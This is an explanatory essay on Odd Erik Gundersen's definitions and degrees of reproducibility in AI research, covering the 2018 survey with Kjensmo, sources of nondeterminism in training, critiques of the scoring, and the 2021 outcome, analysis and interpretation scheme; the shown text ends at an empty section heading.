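# Odd Erik Gundersen's Definitions and Degrees of Reproducibility in AI Research

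## Gundersen, Kjensmo and the parts of an AI experiment

Roughly speaking, a scientific result is reproducible when other researchers can obtain it again by following the original researchers' record. Most AI experiments consist of running a program on stored data, and anyone can copy both, but the same program often gives different numbers on different runs. Researchers have also used the word "reproducible" to mean several different things. The Norwegian computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen has proposed two sets of definitions to clarify the term, the first with Sigbjørn Kjensmo in 2018 and the second alone, in a 2021 essay in a Royal Society journal.

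Gundersen is an associate professor of computer science at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim and, with K. Brent Venable, co-editor in chief of *AI Magazine*. NTNU's staff page *Odd Erik Gundersen* also lists a post as principal AI adviser at the Norwegian Armed Forces' centre for data and AI. Gundersen supervised Kjensmo, then a master's student at NTNU, and formulated the task for Kjensmo's thesis, *Research method in AI* (2017). For the thesis, Kjensmo surveyed 400 conference papers to see how well they documented their experiments. Gundersen and Kjensmo's joint paper, *State of the Art* (2018), is based on the same survey.

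### The need for a definition

Gundersen and Kjensmo wanted to measure how reproducible AI research was, but first they had to define reproducibility. Computer scientists agreed that experimental results should be reproducible, but they meant different things by it. Some meant that a reader could rerun the original code, and others meant that a reader could reach the same finding with new code or new data, so a paper could easily meet one definition and fail the other.

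The best-known figures of the time came from research on computer systems, outside AI. In *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research*, Collberg and Proebsting (2016) describe asking the researchers behind a security paper for their prototype. They got no reply and tried to rebuild it from the text, which used a variable that it never defined. When they made a public-records request for the researchers' emails, the university asked for $2,263.66. They then took 601 papers from conferences and journals of the Association for Computing Machinery. After they excluded papers with no code behind their results, among others, 402 remained. Student assistants searched for the code, wrote to the researchers when they could not find it, and tried to build it (turn the source code into a program that runs).

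The assistants obtained the code and built it within 30 minutes for 32.3% of the 402 papers, according to the technical report behind the article, *Repeatability and Benefaction in Computer Systems Research* by Collberg, Proebsting and Warren (2015). The share rose to 48.3% with no time limit, and to 54.0% when it also included papers whose authors said their code would build with reasonable effort.

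Collberg and Proebsting never checked whether the code they had built gave the published numbers, so they named their measure "weak repeatability". Two later papers each describe the study's 48.3% figure differently, which shows that the field has a problem with its vocabulary. In the original, the figure is for a case where there is ample time but the developer can't be reached. Gundersen and Kjensmo cite 32.3% and 48.3% as the shares that could be repeated without and with the authors' help. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026), which Gundersen co-wrote, gives 48.3% as the share of 601 papers whose code would run, though it adds that nobody had looked at the results.

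The figures are also out of date. At the five leading AI conferences that Coakley and colleagues examined, the share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. The problem with definitions has persisted. *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (Snelleman, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), which Gundersen also co-wrote, reviews attempts to have language models reproduce research automatically. In one 2025 attempt, researchers graded the models against a separate rubric for each paper, and the best model scored 43.4%. In another that year, agents rated the reproducibility of social science papers on a scale from 1 to 4, and the best agent gave the right rating 36.6% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which system was better at reproducing research.

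### One experiment, part by part

Gundersen's usual example is a comparison of programs that read handwritten digits. The programs use MNIST, a classic collection of small images, each showing one digit from 0 to 9 and labelled with the correct answer. Gundersen (2020) breaks such a comparison into steps in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, the essay that gives the second set of definitions. In *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2023) add a specific claim to the example, from a 1998 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues, that a convolutional neural network classifies the digits better than a dense one.

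A neural network is a program with many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts using examples. In a dense network, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. A convolutional network passes small filters across the whole image, so it can detect a pen stroke anywhere in the image.

The claim that the convolutional network does better is the **hypothesis**, a true-or-false statement about the world that the experiment tests. Only 5% of the 400 AI papers in the survey stated a hypothesis explicitly, so readers of the rest have to work out what the experiment was for.

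The hypothesis concerns convolutional networks in general, and that general idea is the **AI method**. The computer runs an **AI program**, a particular implementation of the method with its own shortcuts and perhaps its own bugs. Gundersen and Kjensmo emphasize this distinction. If a low error rate depends on how somebody wrote the code, or on the hardware it ran on, then the paper is wrong to attribute the result to the method.

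The next part of the experiment is the data. Somebody has to gather writers, have them write digits and scan the pages. Somebody then prepares the images, for instance by moving each digit's centre of mass to the middle of the frame. Gundersen points out that even the order of the preparation steps can matter. The researchers then divide the images into three sets. The program learns from the **training data**. The researchers use the **validation data** to choose between versions of the trained program, and they keep the **test data** for the final measurement. One study of MNIST used 60,000 images for training, 7,500 for validation and 2,500 for the test.

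The researchers must also configure the program. **Hyperparameters** are settings that they choose and that training does not learn, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the weights. The **random seed** is the number that starts the computer's pseudo-random number generator, and the same seed produces the same sequence of "random" numbers. The program relies on **ancillary software**, which is all the software that the experiment needs but the researchers did not write, such as the operating system and programming libraries. All of this runs on **hardware**, now usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does thousands of calculations at once.

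When the experiment runs, it produces an **outcome**, which here is the label that each network gives to each test image. The **analysis** is whatever the researchers compute from the outcome, in this case the error rate of each network. The **interpretation** is what they conclude about the hypothesis, here that the convolutional network is better or that it isn't. If a network mislabels 25 of the 2,500 test images on Monday and a different 25 on Tuesday, the outcomes differ, but the analysis gives an error rate of 1% both times and the interpretation stays the same. Gundersen blames much of the confusion over reproducibility on the word "result", which researchers use for both the outcome and the interpretation.

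This scheme fits published AI studies, though identifying their hypotheses takes some interpretation. Snelleman and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, break 20 published AI studies into hypotheses, experiments and interpretations, and asked each study's authors to correct the breakdown. The model had captured every element in 75% of the studies. The authors rewrote about two thirds of the hypotheses, mostly lightly. The hypotheses were reconstructed after the fact because the papers tended to give research questions and findings instead.

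### Why two runs can disagree

When the same team runs the same program again, training starts from different random weights, which can leave the network in a different final state. The program also shuffles the training images before dividing them into batches. Many programs switch off random units during training, a technique called dropout, and many distort the training images at random to add variety. Engineers include this randomness deliberately because it makes training work better.

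In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) measured how much accuracy varies when the random seeds are not fixed. They trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, 16 times on MNIST with the same data, settings, libraries and machine. Test accuracy ranged from 8.6%, slightly below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing, to 99.0%.

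Four of the 16 runs behind that range barely learned anything (they ended at 8.6%, 9.9%, 10.6% and 19.7%), which Pham and colleagues attribute to the random initial weights. Among networks with no such failures, the widest gap was 10.8 percentage points, between 87.8% and 98.6%. This is a fairer measure of the variation, and it is still large compared with the gains that papers report. Pham and colleagues mention a paper that claimed an improvement of 0.8 points over a network called WRN-28-10, whose accuracy they found to vary by up to 2.9 points between runs.

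Fixing the seeds removes the deliberate randomness, but some variation remains. With every seed fixed, LeNet5 still varied by up to 1.2 points, and WRN-28-10, the largest network in the study, ranged from 77.3% to 80.2% on a harder set of images. LeNet5 was the only network for which a statistical test confirmed that fixing the seeds had narrowed the spread. Of 901 researchers and practitioners who answered a survey, 83.8% did not know of this remaining variation or were unsure about it.

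Part of the variation between runs comes from the libraries. One widely used GPU library times several algorithms for the same operation when a program first calls it and keeps the fastest, which can differ from run to run. Parallel processes that prepare the images deliver them in whatever order they finish.

The rest comes from arithmetic. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, so nearly every operation rounds its answer, and the order of additions starts to matter. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, has an extreme example. Add 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtract 10²⁰, and the computer returns 0, because the 0.1 disappeared in the rounding. Do the subtraction first and the 0.1 survives:

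(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

*OPEN-1B* (2026), the report of a fully auditable training run, explains that an ordinary processor adds a long sum from one end to the other, while a GPU splits it across thousands of lanes and combines the pieces in a pattern that depends on the chip. For some operations, the order can change even between two runs on the same GPU. The resulting differences in the sum are tiny, but they can grow because each training step builds on the last. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) cite an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single weight by the smallest amount the machine can represent led to substantial differences in performance.

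Moving an experiment to another computer adds variation to its results. Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023), in *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, ran three experiments five times each in 13 hardware and four software environments, for a total of 780 runs. Accuracy on the same deterministic experiment varied by more than 6% when only the environment changed.

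Engineers can make a program repeat its results exactly, but doing so can slow it down. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, as deterministic from end to end, down to the last bit. It also cites Intel's warning that fixing which instructions its mathematics library uses can more than halve the speed. Even exact repetition only shows what happens with one seed, and another seed might have produced evidence against the hypothesis.

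That can happen in an ordinary comparison. Over 16 runs with fixed seeds, Pham and colleagues found that the network ResNet56 averaged 91.2% accuracy and a smaller relative, ResNet38, averaged 90.3%. A researcher who ran each network once could have gotten ResNet56's worst result (90.4%) and ResNet38's best (91.4%) and published the opposite conclusion, in which case the variation in outcomes would have changed the interpretation as well.

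Coakley and Gundersen ran the largest study so far of how results vary with the random seed, repeating each of 186 experiments in image classification and time series forecasting 100 times with different seeds. They argue that a model's performance is a distribution and that a single figure misrepresents it. The distributions were often lopsided or long-tailed, and the forecasting models produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as the image classifiers. For image classifiers, a good average gave no indication of how consistent the model was. If reproducibility required identical numbers, a great deal of sound work would therefore fail the test. A looser definition needs a rule for how much results can differ and still count as the same.

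### Repeating and reproducing

A team that runs its own experiment again and gets the same result has shown **repeatability**. Gundersen keeps this separate from reproducibility, which takes other people. Gundersen and Kjensmo quote a common piece of advice, that researchers should at the very least be able to reproduce their own results, and answer that this would be repeatability. (Usage varies here too. Collberg and Proebsting call research repeatable when outsiders can rerun it.)

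Gundersen and Kjensmo also require the other people to be independent, which means they work only from the **documentation**, all the text, code and data that the original team has shared. On this reading, a team that got help from the original researchers by email would not count as independent.

They give three reasons for insisting on it. One is motive. Outsiders gain nothing by inflating the performance of a method they did not invent. (A rival might gain by deflating it, of course.)

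Another is tacit knowledge, which the original team never wrote down and may not notice it is relying on. One author told Collberg and Proebsting that only one student, who had since left, knew how to operate the paper's prototype. Gundersen gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go. A group that tried to reproduce its results found that the first paper lacked several details they needed. The original team could have rerun AlphaGo many times without noticing that the paper left these details out.

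The last reason is that outsiders will have different hardware and different copies of the ancillary software, so if they get the same result, it is less likely to be due to the peculiarities of one computer. This is perhaps the most practical of the three reasons, since the environment alone produced a spread of more than 6%.

In 2018 Gundersen and Kjensmo described the gold standard of documentation as a virtual machine in the cloud, a complete simulated computer with the code, data and software already in place. An outsider who starts that machine has no stake in the result and needs no inside knowledge, but has changed nothing about the experiment. In his later essay, Gundersen writes that when other investigators run the same program on the same hardware, the only difference is that "someone else pushes a button", which has little if any value. They learn more if they move the code to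 their own computer, and still more if they write their own code.

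## The three degrees of 2018: experiment, data and method reproducible

The idea that a second team learns more by writing its own code was already central to the 2018 paper. Gundersen and Kjensmo define reproducibility in empirical AI research as the ability of an independent team to produce the same results with the same AI method, using the original team's documentation. Only the method has to stay the same, and the three degrees depend on how much the second team changes the code, the computer and the data.

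A result is **experiment reproducible**, or R1 (2018), when the second team gets it again by running the same implementation on the same data. It is **data reproducible**, or R2 (2018), when the team writes an alternative implementation and still gets the result on the same data. It is **method reproducible**, or R3 (2018), when the team gets the result with an alternative implementation and different data.

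In the comparison of digit classifiers, the second team runs the original code on the MNIST images for R1 (2018). For R2 (2018), it reimplements both networks from the description in the paper and trains them on MNIST. For R3 (2018), it also collects new handwriting samples.

### What counts as the same result

The standard loosens from one degree to the next. At R1 (2018), the numbers should match the original paper's exactly. Gundersen and Kjensmo argue that if the ancillary software is also the same, only the hardware can explain a difference. Pham and colleagues later contradicted this when they found that LeNet5's accuracy varied even on one machine with every seed fixed. A team that reran the original code and got 98.5% instead of the paper's 98.9% would fail the R1 (2018) test even if neither team had made a mistake.

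At R2 (2018), the performance should be the same "if not exactly the same", and any difference could come from the new implementation or the hardware, for instance from different floating-point arithmetic. Gundersen and Kjensmo set no limit for an acceptable difference, so anyone who applies the definition has to choose one. Raff (2019) had to make several such choices in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, after trying to implement the algorithms from 255 papers without looking at their authors' code. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if at least 75% of its claims held up, and accepted a 300-fold speed-up where a paper claimed 700-fold. As a last resort, Raff accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones.

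At R3 (2018) the numbers can differ freely as long as the results support the same hypothesis. The convolutional network has to beat the dense one again, at whatever error rates the new handwriting produces. Gundersen and Kjensmo add that the difference must be statistically significant, and for new discoveries they recommend a p-value threshold of 0.005. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two networks were in fact equally good.)

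Success at R3 (2018) is taken to make it "safe to assume" that the AI method caused the result, since the two experiments shared no code or data. That seems a little strong for one new data set, which may have the same quirks as the old one. A failure is harder to interpret than at the other degrees, because the fault could lie in the new code, the hardware, the new data or the original claim. Perhaps for this reason, Gundersen and two co-authors later reworded R3 (2018) to require "consistent" results instead of the same ones.

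### Generality and documentation

Gundersen and Kjensmo put the degrees in order twice. The first order is by generality, meaning how far the result holds beyond one piece of code and one data set:

R1 < R2 < R3 (2018)

The second is by the documentation that the independent team needs, and it runs the other way:

doc(R3) ⊂ doc(R2) ⊂ doc(R1) (2018)

The sign ⊂ means "is part of". For R3 (2018), the team needs only a description of what the AI method is for and how it works, preferably with pseudocode (an outline of the program written for human readers). For R2 (2018), it also needs the data, including the version and the division into training, validation and test sets. For R1 (2018), it needs all of this plus the experiment, including the code, the hyperparameters and a specification of the hardware and ancillary software.

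Publishers at the time did not require authors to share data or code, so a typical paper supported only R3 (2018). This saved work for the original team and left most of the effort to anyone who wanted to check the result. A successful check would have shown more than any rerun could. But readers who had only the text could not inspect the evidence, and Gundersen and Kjensmo conclude that results published this way are the least trustworthy "from a reproducibility point of view".

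Sharing only written documentation allows the most general reproductions, but it deserves the least trust before anyone has tried to reproduce the work. In his OECD essay *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, Gundersen writes that a hypothesis deserves deeper trust once independent researchers have confirmed it from written documentation alone. He also writes that transparent research is easier to trust because the researchers have nothing to hide. A successful reproduction from text therefore gives strong support, but until somebody attempts one, readers can only go by what the original researchers have shared.

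In *On Reproducible AI* (2018), Gundersen, Gil and Aha describe a conflict of interest between independent researchers and the original ones. Independent researchers would rather have R1 (2018) documentation, which saves them effort and gives them more reason to trust the result. The original researchers may prefer to document only enough for R3 (2018), which is less work and could lead to a more general confirmation of their result.

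### Scoring a paper

To measure how well papers support each degree, Gundersen and Kjensmo chose 16 yes-or-no variables and sorted them into three factors.

- **Method** (5): the problem, the objective, the research method, the research questions and pseudocode.
- **Data** (4): the training data, the validation data, the test data and the results, meaning the program's actual output.
- **Experiment** (7): the hypothesis, the prediction, the method's source code, the hardware, the software dependencies, the experiment setup and the experiment's source code.

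They then defined two sets of scores. The first is all-or-nothing. For an experiment *e*, with ∧ meaning "and":

R1(e) = Method(e) ∧ Data(e) ∧ Exp(e)

R2(e) = Method(e) ∧ Data(e)

R3(e) = Method(e)

Each factor is true only if all its variables are true, so a paper that omits its research questions fails on all three scores, even if its authors have published all their code.

The second set gives partial credit. Here Method(e), Data(e) and Exp(e) are the fractions of each factor's variables that the paper documents, and δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ are weights:

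R1D(e) = [δ₁Method(e) + δ₂Data(e) + δ₃Exp(e)] / (δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃)

R2D(e) = [δ₁Method(e) + δ₂Data(e)] / (δ₁ + δ₂)

R3D(e) = Method(e)

Gundersen and Kjensmo set every weight to 1. Suppose a paper documents 2 of the 5 method variables, 2 of the 4 data variables and 3 of the 7 experiment variables. The fractions are 0.40, 0.50 and about 0.43, which give

R3D = 0.40

R2D = (0.40 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.45

R1D = (0.40 + 0.50 + 0.43) / 3 ≈ 0.44

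Because the factors have equal weights, a variable counts for more when its factor has fewer variables. One more data variable would raise this paper's R1D by 1/12, or about 0.083, while one more experiment variable would raise it by 1/21, or about 0.048. Sharing the test data therefore counts for nearly twice as much as sharing the method's source code. Gundersen and Kjensmo offer no evidence that it improves reproducibility by nearly twice as much.

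### The survey of 400 papers

The 400 papers came from two leading conference series, the International Joint Conference on AI (IJCAI) and the conference of the Association for the Advancement of AI (AAAI). The survey took 100 from each of IJCAI 2013, AAAI 2014, IJCAI 2016 and AAAI 2016. Only the 325 empirical papers received scores. Kjensmo estimated that each paper took 10 to 12 minutes. This involved searching the file for terms such as "hypothesis" and "research question", checking the context of each hit, and then skimming the experimental sections for data sets, hardware, software and settings.

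No paper met any of the all-or-nothing scores, because none documented all five method variables. About 90% documented two or fewer, and 67 papers documented none. Only one paper shared all three data sets and its results. Only 8% of the papers came with the method's source code, and Kjensmo found that just 10 of the 325 (3.1%) had both the code and the data needed to rerun the experiment.

The averaged scores were low and close together.

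| | IJCAI 2013 | AAAI 2014 | IJCAI 2016 | AAAI 2016 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical papers | 71 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 325 |
| R1D | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| R2D | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| R3D | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Gundersen and Kjensmo also tested whether documentation had improved between the 2013–2014 papers and the 2016 papers. The rise in R1D from 0.21 to 0.27 was statistically significant, but the rise in R2D from 0.23 to 0.27 was not, and R3D stayed at 0.26. They took these results as support for their hypothesis that documentation had improved. In the thesis, Kjensmo had looked at the same papers one variable at a time and found no improvement that the margins of error supported.

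The evidence for a rise in R1D is weaker than the significance test suggests. Nearly all of the rise came from IJCAI, where the score went from 0.20 to 0.30, while AAAI's went only from 0.21 to 0.23. The IJCAI 2013 papers were also the only group not sampled at random. By Kjensmo's account, 58 of the 100 came from Gundersen's earlier survey of the conference's track on software agents (the joint paper gives 50). Many of these papers had no training data to share. Kjensmo warned that an apparent increase in shared test data at IJCAI might be due to the sampling, and the same could be true of the rise in R1D.

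### What the 26% measures

The survey's best-known number is the R3D average of 0.26, which researchers have often quoted as a reproducibility rate. Raff managed to reproduce 162 of 255 papers, and calls this 63.5% success rate significantly better than the survey's figure. In 2025 Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues reported on a set of replication attempts in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, where they cited the survey as having "indirectly" estimated the reproducibility of AAAI and IJCAI research at 26%.

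The survey does not seem to support that reading. Kjensmo and Gundersen did not try to reproduce anything, as Kjensmo's thesis states. An R3D of 0.26 means that the average empirical paper documented 26% of the five method variables, or about 1.3 of them. It does not measure how many papers a second team could reproduce. The survey's measure of that would be the all-or-nothing score, which is zero.

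That zero is no better as an estimate, because for six of the 16 variables, including four of the five in the method factor, the survey gave a paper credit only if its authors named the item explicitly. Gundersen and Kjensmo argue that this rule made scoring quick and objective, and that research papers should be explicit anyway. Both are fair points, but the rule lowers the scores. Kjensmo also applied it to "contribution", a variable outside the three factors, and recorded one in 46.8% of the papers while noting that almost all of them described a contribution in some form. If the rule missed other items in the same way, R3D partly measures whether authors used the expected terms.

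The fifth method variable has a different weakness, because a paper without pseudocode scored zero on it no matter how clearly its authors had explained the method in prose. Gundersen, Gil and Aha acknowledge this and add that the problem, goal and research questions may overlap.

Raff's main objection to the survey is that nobody had tested whether its variables make a paper easier to reproduce. Raff's own data allow a partial test, with mixed results. Papers that specified their hyperparameters were more likely to be reproducible, which supports including the experiment setup among the variables. Naming the computing hardware made no significant difference. Papers with detailed, code-like pseudocode did well, but so did papers with none, while terse step-by-step outlines seemed to make a paper harder to follow. The strongest predictor was how many times Raff had to read a paper before getting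 a nearly complete implementation, which none of the 16 variables captures.

Raff's 63.5% is also limited as a reproducibility rate. Raff alone chose the papers, largely out of personal interest, and made all the attempts, one of which took four and a half years on and off. Raff also sent questions about 50 papers to their authors, and reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. Under the 2018 definition, a team that gets such help is not independent. The two percentages therefore count different things, and the gap between them doesn't show whether AI research is more reproducible than Gundersen and Kjensmo feared.

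Some of the survey's figures are shares of papers, and these are safer to quote. For example, Gundersen notes in the OECD essay that only 6% of the papers stated their research questions.

The framework's use as a guide to writing papers does not depend on the 26% figure. Gundersen, Gil and Aha turned it into a checklist and encouraged authors and reviewers to use it for AAAI publications. They say it has 20 recommendations, but the numbered list has 23: five on data, five on source code, three on the AI method and ten on the experiment. In theory, a paper that follows the three on the method supports R3 (2018), one that also follows those on data supports R2 (2018), and R1 (2018) requires the whole list. The checklist also includes recommendations that the survey did not cover, for example that authors give their data and code a licence and a permanent identifier, and explain why they cannot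 meet any recommendation they leave out.

### The same code on new data

The degrees depend on whether the second team uses the original implementation or a new one, and whether it uses the original data or new data. The 2018 scheme covers three of the four possible combinations, leaving out the original implementation run on new data.

Running existing code on new data is ordinary. Suppose a hospital develops a program that finds tumours in scans. It can publish the code but not its patients' scans, and Gundersen, Gil and Aha accept sensitive data as a reason for not sharing. A second hospital then runs the program on its own patients' scans and gets a similar error rate. The result isn't R1 (2018), because the data are different, and it isn't R2 (2018) or R3 (2018), because the implementation is the same. Yet the second hospital has learned something important, that the program works on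 patients other than those its developers used.

In the survey, Kjensmo found 17 papers that shared the code for both the method and the experiment. Ten of them also shared the data, so seven shared the code without the full data. The thesis had a category for papers that shared their code, whether or not they shared the data, but the joint paper dropped it.

Adding a fourth degree would mean that the degrees could no longer be ranked in a single order. The second hospital needs the method description and the code, while a team attempting R2 (2018) needs the method description and the data, so neither set of documentation includes the other. Neither degree is obviously more general either, since a new implementation guards against bugs in the code and new data guard against peculiarities of the data set. In the 2021 essay, Gundersen adds a separate type for shared code without data and renumbers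 the others.

### Two meanings of "degree"

A deeper problem is that "degree" refers both to what the original authors share and to what the second team changes. The definitions of R1 to R3 (2018) describe what the second team does, such as running the same code or writing its own. The scores depend only on what the original authors document in their paper. Gundersen and Kjensmo treat the two as the same because they assume that a second team will use everything it receives.

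Raff's study shows that the degree based on a paper's documentation can differ from the degree based on how the reproduction was done. Some of the 255 papers had public code, which Raff deliberately avoided reading. If such a paper's data and experiment details were also shared, its documentation would qualify it as R1 (2018). But because Raff didn't use the code, a successful attempt would count as R2 (2018), or as R3 (2018) if the data were also new.

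The ambiguity also weakens the argument about conflicting incentives. Gundersen, Gil and Aha suggest that the original researchers may prefer to share less because reproducing a result from less documentation makes it more general. But the generality comes from what the second team changes. A team that has the original code can still write its own, and can then compare the two programs if the results disagree. Withholding the code would increase generality only if teams that had it would use it instead of writing their own. They may well do so, since rerunning code takes much less work than rewriting it, but this does not follow from the definitions.

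## The 2021 definition: degrees of result and types of documentation

In the 2021 essay, Gundersen redefines reproducibility as the ability of independent investigators to reach the same conclusions from an experiment by following the documentation that the original investigators shared. Building on this definition, Gundersen uses separate labels for the documentation behind a reproduction and for how closely the second team matched the original result, both of which "degree" had covered.

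In 2018 the second team had to produce the same results with the same AI method, but under the 2021 definition it has to draw the same conclusion. The team's networks can label the test images differently, and the team can even measure performance in another way, as long as the evidence still supports the original hypothesis. The definition, which Gundersen intends for all sciences, no longer mentions the AI method, but the team must still conduct the same experiment.

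Whether a result counts as reproduced now depends heavily on how the original team words its conclusion. "The convolutional network is better" would still hold after many changes that would make "the convolutional network halves the error rate" false. Since few AI papers state a hypothesis, a second team will often have to decide what the original conclusion was before checking whether it has reached the same one. If researchers disagree about how to interpret an analysis, Gundersen writes, the results are inconclusive and someone has to run new experiments.

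### Three degrees and four types

The degree describes how the second team arrived at the same conclusion.

- **Outcome reproducible (O):** the new experiment produces the same outcome as the original, so the same analysis and interpretation follow.
- **Analysis reproducible (A):** the outcome differs, but the same analysis of it leads to the same conclusion.
- **Interpretation reproducible (I):** the analysis differs, and perhaps the outcome too, but the conclusion is still the same.

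"The same analysis" means the same calculation, which may well give a different number. In the OECD essay, Gundersen renames the last degree "inferentially reproducible" and ranks the degrees by how far the result generalises, with outcome reproducible at the bottom. A conclusion that holds under a different analysis of different outcomes depends less on the details of one experiment.

The type describes the documentation the second team has. With **R1 Description**, the team has only text, which can include pseudocode and an account of how the original team collected its data. With **R2 Code**, it has text and code, ideally including code for preparing the data and analysing the outcome as well as for the AI program. With **R3 Data**, it has text and data, which can include the original outcome. With **R4 Experiment**, it has text, code and data.

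Each reproducibility experiment is classified by a letter and a number, which gives twelve possible codes. In the lecture slides *Operationalizing Reproducibility*, Gundersen (2023) works through two codes at opposite extremes in both letter and number. A team achieves OR4 if it runs the shared code on the shared data, with different hardware and ancillary software, and gets the same outcome. It achieves IR1 if it works from the paper alone, with its own code, data and performance measures, and reaches the same conclusion.

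### Classifying the digit comparison

In their review of sources of irreproducibility, Gundersen and colleagues classify the comparison of digit classifiers as an R3 Data experiment, because it uses the paper and the MNIST images that LeCun and colleagues published. LeCun and colleagues published no code, so the team conducting the experiment has to program the two networks itself.

If the new networks gave every test image the same label as the old ones did, the result would be OR3. In practice the labels will differ, because the code is new and the team is unlikely to have the same 1990s computer. If the convolutional network still has a significantly lower error rate, the result is AR3.

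The team might instead compare the networks by their F1 scores. For each digit, this score combines precision (the share of images the network labelled 7 that really are 7s) with recall (the share of real 7s that the network labelled 7). If the convolutional network has a significantly better F1 score, the result is IR3. F1 score and error rate can disagree when some categories are rare, because a network can fail on a rare category and still have a low overall error rate. The ten digits are about equally common in MNIST, so switching measures is a mild test there.

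These codes can be hard to assign. LeCun and colleagues did not publish the labels that their networks produced, so nobody can check for OR3. The same is true of most AI studies, since the 2018 survey found that only 4% shared their outcomes. LeCun and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty of their error rates without describing exactly how. A second team therefore can't be sure that it is using the same analysis, which makes it hard to tell AR3 from IR3.

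### Two numberings in circulation

The new types roughly reverse the 2018 numbering.

| 2018 degree | 2021 type | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (2018), experiment reproducible | R4 Experiment | Text, code and data |
| R2 (2018), data reproducible | R3 Data | Text and data |
| R3 (2018), method reproducible | R1 Description | Text |
| None | R2 Code | Text and code |

R2 Code fills a gap in the 2018 scheme, which had no label for the case of the hospital that runs another hospital's program on its own scans. But the old numbers all changed meaning. R1, for example, changed from the most documentation to the least.

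Both numberings are still in use. *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (Hernández González and Colom, 2023) gives the 2018 version, in which R1 covers the experiment, data and method together. Gundersen and colleagues used the 2021 version in their 2023 review. Readers can't tell much from "R1", "R2" or "R3" without the name or the year.

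The words "type" and "degree" have changed places too. An early version of the essay, which Gundersen posted online, calls O, A and I "types" and R1 to R4 "degrees" in both the abstract and the text. Gundersen's tutorial slides in *Making Your Research Reproducible* do the same, and two of them also switch the numbers for code and data. That slip is easy to make because the scheme doesn't rank code and data against each other.

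### Matching an outcome without the data

The grid of twelve codes includes OR1 and OR2, where the second team gets the same outcome without receiving the original data. This makes no sense for the digit comparison, because the outcome is a set of labels for particular images, and a team that collected new handwriting has no labels for the original images to compare. Both experiments might give an error rate of 1%, but then only the numbers in the analysis would match. Gundersen accepts in the OECD essay that outcome reproducibility requires exactly the same data. He adds that studies outside computing will practically never achieve it, since people who retake a survey are unlikely to give identical answers.

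OR1 and OR2 should therefore be empty for most, but perhaps not all, of machine learning. A program that learns a board game by playing against itself generates its own data, so the code might be enough for OR2 if it ran deterministically. A paper can also describe a small puzzle completely in words, which would allow OR1.

More commonly, a paper names a public data set without providing it. In their 2025 replication study, Gundersen and colleagues searched the web for such data sets. If they found the data but no code, they classified the paper as R3 Data, even when its authors had not posted the data themselves. This is sensible, but it stretches the idea of documentation that the original team has shared.

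### Rerunning someone else's code

Suppose a stranger runs the original code on the original data, using an identical computer with identical libraries, and gets the same labels. The stranger is independent, has followed the shared documentation and reaches the same conclusion, so by the wording of the definition this is a successful reproduction and would count as OR4.

Gundersen sees little value in such a rerun but still counts it as repeatability. He gives the missing condition at the end of the essay, where he writes that a reproducibility experiment must differ from the original in some ways and match it in others. A different computer with different ancillary software is enough. The definition would have been clearer if it had included this condition.

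Gundersen may also be underrating the rerun. It provides almost no new evidence about the hypothesis, but it does check that the published code produces the published numbers. That check is useful because failure is common. Gundersen and colleagues themselves cite a 2022 study in which Arvan, Pina and Parde tried to reproduce eight papers on language processing from their open code and data and succeeded with 25% of them.

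### Changing one part at a time

Gundersen repeats in the essay that a result reproduced from less documentation is more general. The objection to the 2018 version still applies, because the generality comes from what the second team changes. In their review, Gundersen and colleagues suggest that providing less documentation can force the second team to make such changes.

Gundersen models an experiment as a tree of tasks. The digit comparison splits into tasks such as preparing the images, and each of these splits into smaller ones. The branches end in actions, the exact steps the computer executes. A paper normally describes the tasks and leaves the actions to the code, because prose is too imprecise to specify them and papers are too short to include them all.

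A team that has the whole experiment can replace one part and keep the rest. It could rewrite the convolutional network but leave the dense one alone, swap two steps in preparing the images, or run both original networks on new handwriting samples. If the conclusion changes, the team knows which part to examine. A team that works from the text alone changes everything at once, so it can't tell which change to examine.

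When a team changes one part at a time, any error in the unchanged parts carries over each time. A complete reimplementation with new data is a stronger test of the hypothesis, but a team with full documentation can also do one.

The twelve codes don't record any of this. A team that changed only the computer and a team that rewrote one of the networks could both report AR4, though the second learned more. The type also depends on what the original researchers shared in Gundersen's 2021 essay, but on what the independent researchers relied on in his OECD essay. If a team has the text, code and data but ignores the code and writes its own, its experiment is R4 Experiment by the 2021 wording and R3 Data by the OECD wording.

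The OECD wording is more useful because it describes what the second team did. Gundersen and colleagues seem to apply it to Raff's attempts, which avoided the original authors' code, when they say that these attempts could be either R1 Description or R3 Data.

### The 2025 replication study

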